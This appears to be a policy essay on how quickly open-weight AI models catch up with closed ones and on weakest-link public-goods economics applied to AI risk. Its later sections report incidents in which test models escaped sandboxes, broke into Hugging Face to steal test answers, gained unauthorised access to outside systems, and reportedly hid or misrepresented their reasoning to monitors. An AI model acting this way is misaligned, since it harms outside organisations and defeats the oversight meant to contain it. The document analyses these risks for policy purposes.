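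Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi completed the attack on the first range in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference that could easily be chance. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither model finished the hardest range, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had already completed. Each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42, and Kimi refused none of the tasks.

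### Why the figures differ

Estimates so far range from two to seven months for models released in the second half of 2026. Some of that variation comes from the tests rather than the models. GLM-5.2 is a good example because several groups measured it. The online tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which measures general ability, while CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers both general ability and hacking.

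| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index (*How far behind is open-source AI?*) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Hacking (CAISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Narrow hacking tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| General ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest that hacking skills spread faster than general ability, although comparing Raschka's figure of three months with Epoch AI's six to seven would suggest the opposite.

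Estimates of the delay depend partly on whether developers can see the test questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison using 17 benchmarks, found a lag of roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on material that resembles a public test, or the answers can enter their training data by accident. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on its own unpublished software test.

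Easy tests also make models look closer together. On one high-school mathematics test, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Mythos Preview 99.5%. On CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 42% and 80%. To combine such different results, CAISI uses a statistical method that estimates task difficulty and model ability together. On its scale, a lead of *d* points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(*d*/400). If one model has even odds of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has odds of ten to one, or about a 91% chance.

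Tests also go out of date, which complicates comparisons over several years. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, divides the history of open models into eras and judges each by the benchmarks that mattered at the time. Because the benchmarks change, it is hard to say whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figures for the lag in hacking fell between 2025 and 2026, but Epoch AI's general figure rose slightly, and both changes are smaller than the spread in the table for a single model.

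Some models also have uneven skills. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's general index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra on 53. Yet K3.1 Pro could not complete AISI's hardest range, which Astra could. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain a similar mismatch in the earlier Kimi K3. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, and Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so any data Moonshot collected that way would contain few examples of hacking. This is plausible, but nobody outside Moonshot knows what was in the training data. If a lack of examples did limit K3, Moonshot soon overcame it.

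### How developers' choices change the lag

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (2026) describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training. During this training, Moonshot noticed that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was rising steadily. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks among the many that the model practised by trial and error. For the open-weight release, Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. The removal did not affect whatever K3 had already learned.

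Moonshot then used an in-house test to compare versions trained with and without the removed material. The test used recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code it chose. The version trained with the removed material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version, trained without it, solved 81%. K3 had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

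The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the gain over K3. It may have made even less difference to what attackers can get, because DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test.

Maier reports that Moonshot also had a rule about timing because it did not want open weights to advance the absolute frontier of hacking. The company said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Part of the measured lag therefore results from company policy, which could change. AISI's December test used a model that its developer had deliberately weakened, and the full-strength version might well have shown a shorter lag.

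Developers of closed models can also shorten the measured lag by delaying public release. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Raschka counts only publicly available models, so the lag would not be measured from a limited release like this. If a company holds back a finished model for three months before releasing it publicly, the lag counted from public release is three months shorter than the lag counted from completion, even though competitors have not caught up any faster.

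### What the lag leaves out

Published lags provide little information about models that companies have not released. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and could not rule out that it had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking. A model at that level could, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. For accidents inside a developer, the relevant frontier includes unreleased models from the day they exist.

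We also can't infer from a past lag how long the next jump in capability will take to spread. Such jumps can be large. In the tests on real software and hardware reported in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 17%. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models will probably reach today's closed frontier in 2027, though this forecast could be wrong in either direction.

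There is much less evidence about other dangerous capabilities. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites tests by the non-profit SaferAI that put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks as well as hacking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, but it measured compliance and detail, not correctness. Neither result shows how much the model would help someone in a laboratory. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. That is close to its figure for hacking, but two skills are too few to show that other capabilities spread at the same pace.

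The simulated networks are also easier targets than many real ones. The Last Ones has no human defenders or defensive software, and a model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. Its builders also deliberately included a route to the end. In their July test, UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" when directed to and given initial access. The ranges in the December test had stronger security measures but still no active human defenders.

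However, an attacker may not need frontier ability. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, which reveal where the browser's flaws are. For six Firefox releases, the model turned the fixes into working exploits that needed only one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the frontier by Epoch AI's measure, but an attacker would only need it to write the exploit before users received the update.

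The lag also varies with the equipment an attacker can afford. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly three trillion weights, far too many for an ordinary computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's general performance within a year. A person with one such card may therefore wait some months longer than a group that can rent a rack of specialised chips.

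## When shared safety is set by the smallest effort

A short capability lag means many developers may soon need to take precautions against the same danger. How much one careless developer matters depends on how the developers' efforts combine. Economists have studied this question since the 1980s, mostly as it applies to sea walls, diseases and computer networks.

The standard example comes from Jack Hirshleifer, who in 1983 imagined a low-lying island called Anarchia. Each resident builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast. The sea floods the whole island once it rises above the lowest dyke, so that dyke sets everyone's level of protection, and anyone who builds higher wastes the extra effort.

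Protection from the sea is a public good on this island, because all the residents share it. Economists had usually assumed that the supply of a public good is the sum of what people contribute. Hirshleifer pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways. If *n* parties make efforts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the three main rules are:

- Weakest-link: safety depends on the smallest effort, min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ).
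- Total-effort: safety depends on the sum, *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ.
- Best-shot: safety depends on the largest effort, max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ).

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates all three cases with a city under attack. If the builders all add to the strength of a single wall, their total effort matters. If the wall varies in height, the lowest point matters. If there are several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters.

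Suppose three parties make efforts of 1, 4 and 7. Their shared safety is 1 under the weakest-link rule, 12 under total-effort and 7 under best-shot. If the party at 4 raises its effort to 5, only the total-effort figure changes.

### Public goods between states

In *Why cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett applies these ideas to global public goods. These goods benefit people in every country, but there is no world government to order anyone to supply them. He adds two categories, mutual restraint and coordination. The table condenses one that AI Impacts (2016) reproduces from the book.

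| Category | Supply depends on | Examples | Is enforcement difficult? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best effort by one state or group of states | Asteroid defence, new knowledge | Not normally |
| Weakest link | The weakest individual effort | Disease eradication, securing nuclear materials | Yes, unless coordination is enough |
| Aggregate effort | The total effort of all states | Limiting climate change, protecting the ozone layer | Yes |
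| Mutual restraint | States not doing something | Non-use of nuclear weapons, bans on nuclear tests | Yes |
| Coordination | States doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time or building oil tankers | No, but enough states must take part |

Mutual restraint and coordination are things states do, and neither implies a particular formula for how their efforts combine. For example, a ban on nuclear tests might be a weakest-link good that collapses after one violation, or each violation might weaken it a little.

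Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) gives drug resistance as an example of a weakest-link problem. If doctors in one country prescribe antibiotics carelessly, resistant bacteria can develop there and spread to countries whose doctors were careful. Climate change is different because small contributions hardly matter. In *Why Cooperate?* (2009), a review of Barrett's book, Anomaly writes that the world could limit warming without Monaco's help.

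Anomaly also thinks Barrett stretches the idea of a public good too far by applying it to human rights and to a ban on genetic enhancement, since not everyone regards these as benefits. Varian's model can account for some of this disagreement because each party can value the shared good differently.

### Why the least willing party sets the ceiling

Varian had computer systems in mind, whose reliability depends on the work of several people. Each party *i* chooses an effort *x*ᵢ, which costs it *c*ᵢ per unit. It gets a benefit worth *v*ᵢ if the system works, and the probability of that is *P*. Under the weakest-link rule, party *i* can expect to receive

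*v*ᵢ *P*(min *x*) − *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

where min *x* is the smallest effort anyone makes. More effort raises *P*, but each extra unit raises it by less than the one before.

Suppose first that all the others are making a large effort, so that party *i* alone determines the minimum. A little more effort brings it *v*ᵢ*P*′(*x*) per unit, where *P*′(*x*) is the rate at which the probability rises, and costs it *c*ᵢ. The party therefore keeps adding effort until

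*v*ᵢ*P*′(*x*) = *c*ᵢ, or *P*′(*x*) = *c*ᵢ/*v*ᵢ

This level is the party's personal ceiling. Since *P*′ falls as effort rises, a party with a lower ratio of benefit to cost, *v*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ, has a lower ceiling.

Now suppose another party makes less effort than party *i*'s ceiling. Party *i* does best to match that lower effort, because doing less would lose safety that it thinks is worth the effort, and doing more would add effort without adding safety. Every party reasons the same way, so none makes more effort than the lowest ceiling, which belongs to the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost.

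The lowest ceiling is only an upper limit, and the parties may end up well below it. If they all make the same effort, at any level from zero up to that ceiling, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no party can gain by changing its own effort while the others keep theirs. All the parties prefer the equilibria with higher effort, but none can reach one without the others.

Under the total-effort rule, the party with the *highest* ratio of benefit to cost determines the outcome. In Varian's model, that party makes all the effort and the others free-ride, contributing nothing. A party can't free-ride on a weakest-link good, because if it stops contributing, it loses its own protection too.

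### An example with three states

Let *P*(*x*) = 1 − *e*^(−*x*), so that zero effort has no chance of success and a very large effort is almost certain to succeed. Every state pays 1 per unit of effort. State A values safety at 20, B at 10 and C at 2.

The probability rises at the rate *P*′(*x*) = *e*^(−*x*), so a state that values safety at *v* stops where *v* × *e*^(−*x*) = 1. Its ceiling is therefore the natural logarithm of *v*, which is 3.00 for A, 2.30 for B and 0.69 for C. The best outcome the states can reach voluntarily is for all three to stop at *x* = 0.69, where the probability of success is 0.50.

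The joint optimum is the level of effort that maximizes the three states' total benefits minus their total costs. Together they value safety at 32, and raising the minimum by one unit costs them 3, since all three have to increase their effort. They should raise the minimum until 32 × *e*^(−*x*) = 3, which gives *x* = 2.37 and a probability of success of 0.91.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
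| Value of safety | 20 | 10 | 2 | 32 |
| Personal ceiling | 3.00 | 2.30 | 0.69 | |
| Net benefit at *x* = 0.69 | 9.31 | 4.31 | 0.31 | 13.92 |
| Net benefit at *x* = 2.37 | 15.76 | 6.70 | −0.55 | 21.90 |

The joint optimum is worth almost 8 more in total, but it would leave C worse off than if nobody did anything. A and B together gain 8.84 and C loses 0.86, so A and B could compensate C and still be much better off.

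Below 0.69, all three states want the minimum to rise, and they only have to raise their efforts together. Above 0.69, their interests conflict. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), a short correction to the original paper, compares this upper range to a bargain in which one side can gain only at the other's expense.

If A came to value safety at 200, the voluntary outcome would not change. If C's value rose from 2 to 4, the probability of success would rise from 0.50 to 0.75. A newcomer that valued safety at 1.5 would lower it to 0.33, and one that valued safety at 1 or less would make no effort, leaving everyone unprotected.

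This is why a weakest-link system in Varian's model tends to become less reliable as more parties join. If the parties' costs vary at random, a larger group is likely to include someone with a higher cost than anyone in a smaller group.

With the same three states and the total-effort rule, A would supply 3.00 units by itself and the probability of success would be 0.95, only slightly below the joint optimum of 0.97. The weakest-link rule does so much harm in this example because the states value safety so differently.

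### When the parties are alike

The weakest-link rule causes much less trouble if all the states are identical. Each state wants to stop where *v* × *P*′(*x*) = *c*. For *n* such states together, the benefits and the costs are both *n* times as large, so the joint optimum is where *n* × *v* × *P*′(*x*) = *n* × *c*, which gives the same *x*. Three states that each valued safety at 10 would all choose 2.30, the joint optimum, and reach a probability of 0.90. Under the total-effort rule, they would supply 2.30 between them when the optimum was 3.40.

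Identical states therefore only need to coordinate on the best equilibrium, and don't need a treaty that makes any of them do more than it wants to. But coordinating can be difficult. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* reproduces a small game from a textbook that Hirshleifer co-wrote. Each of two players gives up 1 to contribute and receives 2 if both contribute, for a net gain of 1. If only one contributes, that player loses 1 and the other gets nothing. Contributing therefore makes sense only for a player who trusts the other to contribute too.

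Hirshleifer expected players to settle on the best equilibrium, since all of them prefer it, but Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, note that laboratory experiments have not supported this. It helps if the parties can watch one another. Varian shows that if they act in turn and each sees what the others have done, the only reasonable outcome is the best one, because the first party knows that the next, up to its own ceiling, will match it. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) reaches a related result for parties that can commit in advance to a rule for responding to the others, and recommends a commitment to match the lowest investment. A party bound in this way can offer high effort without the risk of being the only one to make it.

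These results assume that the parties know one another's costs. Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information and the "Weakest Link" Aggregator Function* covers the case where each party's costs are private. Even if nothing distinguishes the parties beforehand, the best equilibrium in that case is inefficient. A party has reason to hold back if its partner might have high costs, because any effort beyond the partner's would be wasted.

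Smallpox shows how much can go wrong even when the incentives are good. In the chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett asks whether the last infected country would want to eliminate a disease once every other country had done so. If it would, eradication is a coordination problem; otherwise, someone has to change that country's incentives.

Eradicating smallpox was an easier problem of this kind, but the campaign still came close to failing. It cost about $100 million more than continuing to control the disease, and afterwards the world gained about $1.35 billion a year. Barrett concludes that coordination should have been enough, except that some poor countries lacked the means to eliminate the disease and needed outside help.

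### Between the smallest effort and the sum

Few real problems follow the weakest-link rule exactly. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) therefore pays more attention to *weaker-link* goods, for which the smallest effort matters most, followed by the second smallest, and so on. On a hilly island, for example, one resident's higher dyke might keep some land dry even after the sea has come in elsewhere. Arce and Sandler also cite pest control and protection against computer viruses.

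Hirshleifer's correction includes a simple formula in which safety is a weighted sum of everyone's efforts, with the weights assigned in order from the smallest effort to the largest. If all the weights are 1, this is the total-effort rule. If the smallest effort has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, it is the weakest-link rule. Weights that decline gradually give a rule between the two. For example, with weights of 1, ½ and ¼, efforts of 1, 4 and 4 produce 4 units of safety. One more unit of effort from the least careful party adds 1 unit of safety, while one more from either of the others adds only ¼.

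A weaker-link good is not necessarily easier to supply than a weakest-link one. Careful parties get something for their extra effort, but this also makes free-riding possible again. Arce and Sandler show this with two games in which each of two parties contributes 0, 1 or 2 units, at a cost of 2 per unit. The games differ in how quickly the returns to effort diminish.

| Efforts of the two parties | Benefit to each, weak diminishing returns | Benefit to each, strong diminishing returns |
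|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 and 0 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 2 and 1 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 2 and 2 | 8 | 8 |

In both games the parties do best jointly if each contributes 2 units, which gives each a net benefit of 8 − 4 = 4. With weak diminishing returns this can last, but only just, because a party that cut its contribution to 1 unit would also get 4. With strong diminishing returns, a party that made the same cut would get 6.5 − 2 = 4.5, and the other would then do better to contribute nothing. In the end, one party contributes 1 unit and gets a net benefit of 1, while the other contributes nothing and gets 3.

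Cornes and Hartley studied a family of rules that runs from the minimum through the sum to the maximum. Under fairly general assumptions about what people want, they prove that a weaker-link good has exactly one equilibrium. As the rule approaches the weakest-link rule, this equilibrium approaches one of that rule's many equilibria, but typically not the best one. This adds a theoretical reason to the experimental evidence for doubting that parties left to themselves would reach the lowest ceiling.

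### Objections to the island

Brooks argues that even Anarchia is a poor example of a weakest-link good, because a resident can build a dyke around all of their own land instead of just along the coast. This protects them even if a neighbour neglects the coastal dyke.

Suppose the island is a square divided equally between two residents, and that a dyke of a certain height costs 1 for each side of the square. Each resident has two sides' worth of coast, so a dyke along it costs 2. A dyke along the boundary between them costs 1 more. The more worried resident can therefore pay 3 instead of 2 and be safe whatever the other does.

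Brooks finds similar problems with other favourite examples. Wartime convoys, which supposedly moved at the speed of the slowest ship, left behind ships with engine trouble, and the fast *Queen Mary* crossed most of the Atlantic unescorted. In the First World War, an enemy could overrun part of a front without the rest collapsing. *Wresting Land from the Sea* makes the same objection to the dyke example, since an owner could build a "dyke only around his property" and neighbours might agree to share the cost of a common one.

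The objection limits where the mathematics applies but, as Brooks accepts, does not make it wrong. The least willing party determines everyone's safety only if the others have no practical way to protect themselves separately. If they have one, they can limit their losses from someone else's carelessness.

Separate protection still costs money, which gives neighbours a different reason to cooperate. On the square island, the two residents would pay 5 in total if one built a dyke round their own land and the other built only along the coast. A shared dyke around the whole island would cost 4. Rich countries faced a similar choice over smallpox. They had eliminated the disease at home long before the rest of the world, but had to keep vaccinating people in case it came back. According to the estimates Barrett cites, global eradication was worth about $350 million a year to them.

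### Independent chances of disaster

Dykes protect against one rising sea that tests them all. Some dangers instead come from the parties themselves, each of which might cause a disaster on its own. If each of *n* developers has a probability *p* of causing one in a given year, and their chances are independent, then the probability that all of them avoid it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability of at least one disaster is therefore

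1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 2%, the risk is 9.6% a year with five developers and 63.6% with fifty. The risk rises with the number of developers even if the newcomers are no more careless than the rest, whereas fifty equally careful residents of Anarchia would be as safe as five.

| Developers | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
|---|---|
| 5, each with a 2% risk | 9.6% |
| 50, each with a 2% risk | 63.6% |
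| 49, each with a 2% risk, and one with none | 62.8% |
| 25, each with a 2% risk | 39.7% |
| 50, each with a 1% risk | 39.5% |

Making one of the fifty perfectly safe hardly helps. Halving everyone's risk helps about as much as halving the number of developers.

If the developers differ, we multiply their separate chances of avoiding a disaster. Suppose that four have a risk of 0.5% and the fifth has a risk of 8%. The average is still 2%, and the overall risk is 9.8%. The overall risk would fall to 2.5% if the fifth became as careful as the others, but only to 8% if the other four eliminated their risk entirely. A very careless developer can therefore make this situation much like a weakest-link one, although everyone else's precautions still reduce the risk somewhat.

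*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses the same formula over longer periods. If *E* people or groups can each end civilisation, and each has a probability *P* of doing so in any year, the chance of surviving for *y* years is (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*). The risk reaches 50% after roughly 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years. If *P* is 2%, that is about seven years when *E* is 5 and eight months when *E* is 50.

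Sotos made a rough estimate of how many people might one day be able to misuse a catastrophic genetic technique by counting the scientists who had published at least five articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, about 180,000 people. For civilisation to have at least an even chance of lasting a century, each of them would need to have less than about a one in 26 million chance per year of setting off a disaster. The count is probably much too high, since a scientist who can publish on genetics may be unable to make a weapon or deliver it. For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts *E* at only about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia.

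The formula also assumes that developers fail independently. If fifty developers all relied on the same faulty component, so that they failed together or not at all, the risk would be 2%, not 63.6%. The probabilities may change over time too, for instance if a near miss makes everyone more careful.

Independent chances also affect how much each party is willing to spend. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, consider computers on a network, where a hacker who breaks into one can often reach the rest. An owner faces a 10% chance of losing 1,000 to a break-in through their own machine, and can pay to remove that risk. Every other unprotected machine has a 20% chance of passing on a break-in that causes the same loss, and a second break-in does no further damage.

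If all the other machines are protected, an owner should be willing to pay up to 100 to protect their own. With one unprotected machine elsewhere, that limit falls to 80, because the owner may suffer the loss anyway. With nine, it falls to about 13. If protection costs 95, two owners will either both buy it or both go without, depending on what each expects the other to do.

The result resembles the choice between equilibria on Anarchia, but here an owner whose neighbours do nothing still gets some benefit from protection. If protection is cheap enough, some owners will buy it whatever their neighbours do, which makes it more worthwhile for the others. Heal and Kunreuther later extended the model to parties with different costs and risks, and worked out when investment by a few parties would lead all the rest to invest.

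## Which AI dangers depend on the least cautious developer

The least cautious developer matters more for some dangers than for others. A criminal who wants help with hacking can look for the model with the weakest safeguards. An accident can happen at any developer whose systems are capable enough to cause one. A government that attacks a rival with AI may have been careful throughout.

### Hacking

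Safeguards against hacking come close to the weakest-link rule once someone has published the weights of a capable model. If ten developers have models that can break into a company's network and nine of them reliably refuse to help, an attacker can use the tenth, and better filters on the other nine would make no difference. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

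Publishing weights also makes the minimum hard to raise. A careless resident of Anarchia can build a higher dyke next year, but a developer who regrets a release cannot withdraw it and can only make the next one safer. This is why AISI calls the risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". The minimum depends on every capable model that anyone has published, even if its developer has since become careful. An old model becomes less dangerous only as the potential targets of misuse improve their defences.

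Cyber attacks that use AI agents cross borders easily. *BOSSAI*, a November 2026 report by the security company Acronis, describes one operator who used 12 AI agents to target organisations, including Taiwan's emergency services, in 11 countries. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that hackers are turning into "AI agent babysitters" who supervise models that attack websites on their own.

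Some attackers use closed-weight models, which they would have little reason to do if only the weakest safeguards mattered. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, analyses prompts that Cisco's security researchers collected from attackers' own computers, which were running tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. These attackers may have found the closed models more capable, or their refusals easy to get round. Because the prompts come from cloud-based tools, they can't show how many other attackers prefer open-weight models. Still, a company that bans such users will at least inconvenience some of them, so hacking is a weaker-link problem, where the smallest effort matters most but the others count too.

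In defence, by contrast, the best defender's work can benefit everyone. When someone finds a flaw in widely used software and writes a fix, the fix can protect every user, though each organisation still has to install it.

Safeguards can also hinder defenders. In July 2026, analysts at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models online, were investigating a break-in. According to iTnews' *OpenAI models running benchmark breached AI platform Hugging Face*, guardrails on commercial models led them to switch to a Chinese one. A filter that blocks questions about malicious code also blocks some people trying to stop it, so requiring all developers to refuse as much as the strictest one does might not make everyone safer.

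### Biological weapons

An attacker who wants advice on a pathogen also needs only one model that will answer. But growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus take equipment, materials and practice, which no model can supply by answering questions.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that, on written tests, the models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models also raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%.

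Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this help carries over to a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, and paid them to work alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Everyone received safety training, but nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use.

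The tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a type of virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

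The AI group did somewhat better at the intermediate stages. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

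The trial is useful evidence about the least cautious developer because its models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. It roughly compares a world where some developer offers this help unfiltered with one where no AI help is available. For beginners using mid-2025 models, even that difference was modest.

It is less clear whether laboratory work will remain an obstacle. Hong and colleagues planned their trial for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

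Some of the obstacles were not physical. Cell culture requires careful manual technique, but both groups did much better at it than the researchers expected. DNA assembly was harder, partly because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Later models may stop making such mistakes, but replacing a demonstration may be harder, since both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

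A real attacker would face some difficulties that the participants did not, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the steps into one project. But the attacker might also have more training, more time or a better model. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

The trial also fixed the number of people who tried. Outside the trial, AI might encourage more people to make an attempt. The AI group did start more of the tasks. If twice as many people tried, the expected number of successes would double even if each person's chance of success stayed the same.

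If later models give beginners substantial help, a careless developer could matter even more in biology than in hacking. Hackers with the same tool usually cause many separate losses, but a single release of a contagious pathogen could harm every country.

### Accidents and loss of control

The break-in that Hugging Face's analysts were investigating came from OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that it had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. It had reduced the models' refusals and left out its usual filters to measure the most they could do. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models could install software packages through an internal server.

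The models found an unknown flaw in that server's software and used it to get out. They moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with an internet connection. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test, so they broke into its systems using stolen credentials and more unknown flaws. They took the solutions from its database. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

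Nobody at OpenAI intended this, and no outsider had misused the models; the missing precaution was better containment. OpenAI says the unreleased model was a research prototype it never meant to release, so a rule about releasing models would not have covered it. A rule requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities might even have called for the kind of test that went wrong.

Anthropic, another leading developer, had the same problem as OpenAI. Later that month it disclosed that its Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing (CBS News, *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing*). By September it had found a fourth case (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). Both companies present themselves as careful about safety.

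*Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour, including attempts to bypass guardrails and escape test environments. Most were not known to have caused harm. Some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so we can't calculate an accident rate from this total. In one such test, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 could not solve the task without escaping, and it tried to escape in 1.5% of runs.

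Accidents fit the formula for independent chances better than the weakest-link rule. Each developer's chance of causing one depends on its models' capabilities as well as its caution. A careless developer with a weak model could not have caused the Hugging Face incident, because the model would not have found the flaws.

Suppose a leading developer's containment stops 99% of serious escape attempts, but its models make 1,000 of them a year. A careless follower's containment stops only half, but its weaker models make only four attempts a year. We would expect ten escapes a year at the leader and two at the follower, so the more cautious developer would be the more dangerous one.

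Some employees doubt that more of the usual caution would be enough. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Its more than two dozen sources described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and said that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

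The sources are anonymous and the article gives no test results, so outsiders cannot judge how severe the problem is. But the sources are close to the work, and neither company denied their account in the replies Mills quotes. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

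If nobody knows how to control the strongest models, raising every developer to the standard of the most careful one will not solve the problem. Research into control is closer to a best-shot good, because one group could discover a method and share it, although every developer would still have to use it. Until someone finds a method, the surest precaution is not to build or run models that nobody can control, and the leading developers will face that choice first.

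### Deliberate use by a state

A government that uses AI to attack another country's power grid may have tested the model thoroughly, secured its weights and kept officials in charge throughout. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) includes nation states among those who might misuse AI, and notes that in such cases the system may work exactly as its designers planned. The danger comes from the government's intentions, and better engineering could make the attack more effective.

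A minimum standard of caution could still prevent some related harms. It might stop a military system from getting out of its owner's control, or make it harder for terrorists to steal, much as Permissive Action Links guarded against unauthorised use of nuclear warheads. Neither measure would stop the owner from deliberately using the weapon. A developer's terms of use may not stop a state either. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited this.

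Barrett's category of mutual restraint fits this danger better than any rule about caution. Each state holds back because it expects others to do the same or because it fears retaliation. The danger comes from a state with both the capability and a reason to attack, which may be neither the least cautious nor the most advanced.

Restraint could become harder to maintain as capabilities spread to other developers. When only two governments can carry out a type of attack, the victim has a good idea whom to blame. Once criminals can carry out the same attack with a downloaded model, a government can more plausibly deny responsibility, so the threat of retaliation becomes less convincing.

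### Whether the argument excuses the leaders

The accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic support a serious objection to focusing on the least cautious developer, which is that leading developers create the new dangers and laggards only reproduce them later. A government in a leading country can also use that focus to avoid regulating its own companies, on the grounds that domestic rules are pointless while foreign developers can still build the same thing. Kenneth Rogoff, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, writes in *The AI arms race is putting safety last*, published in Pearls and Irritations, that American technology firms' main argument against regulation is that the country would lose ground to China.

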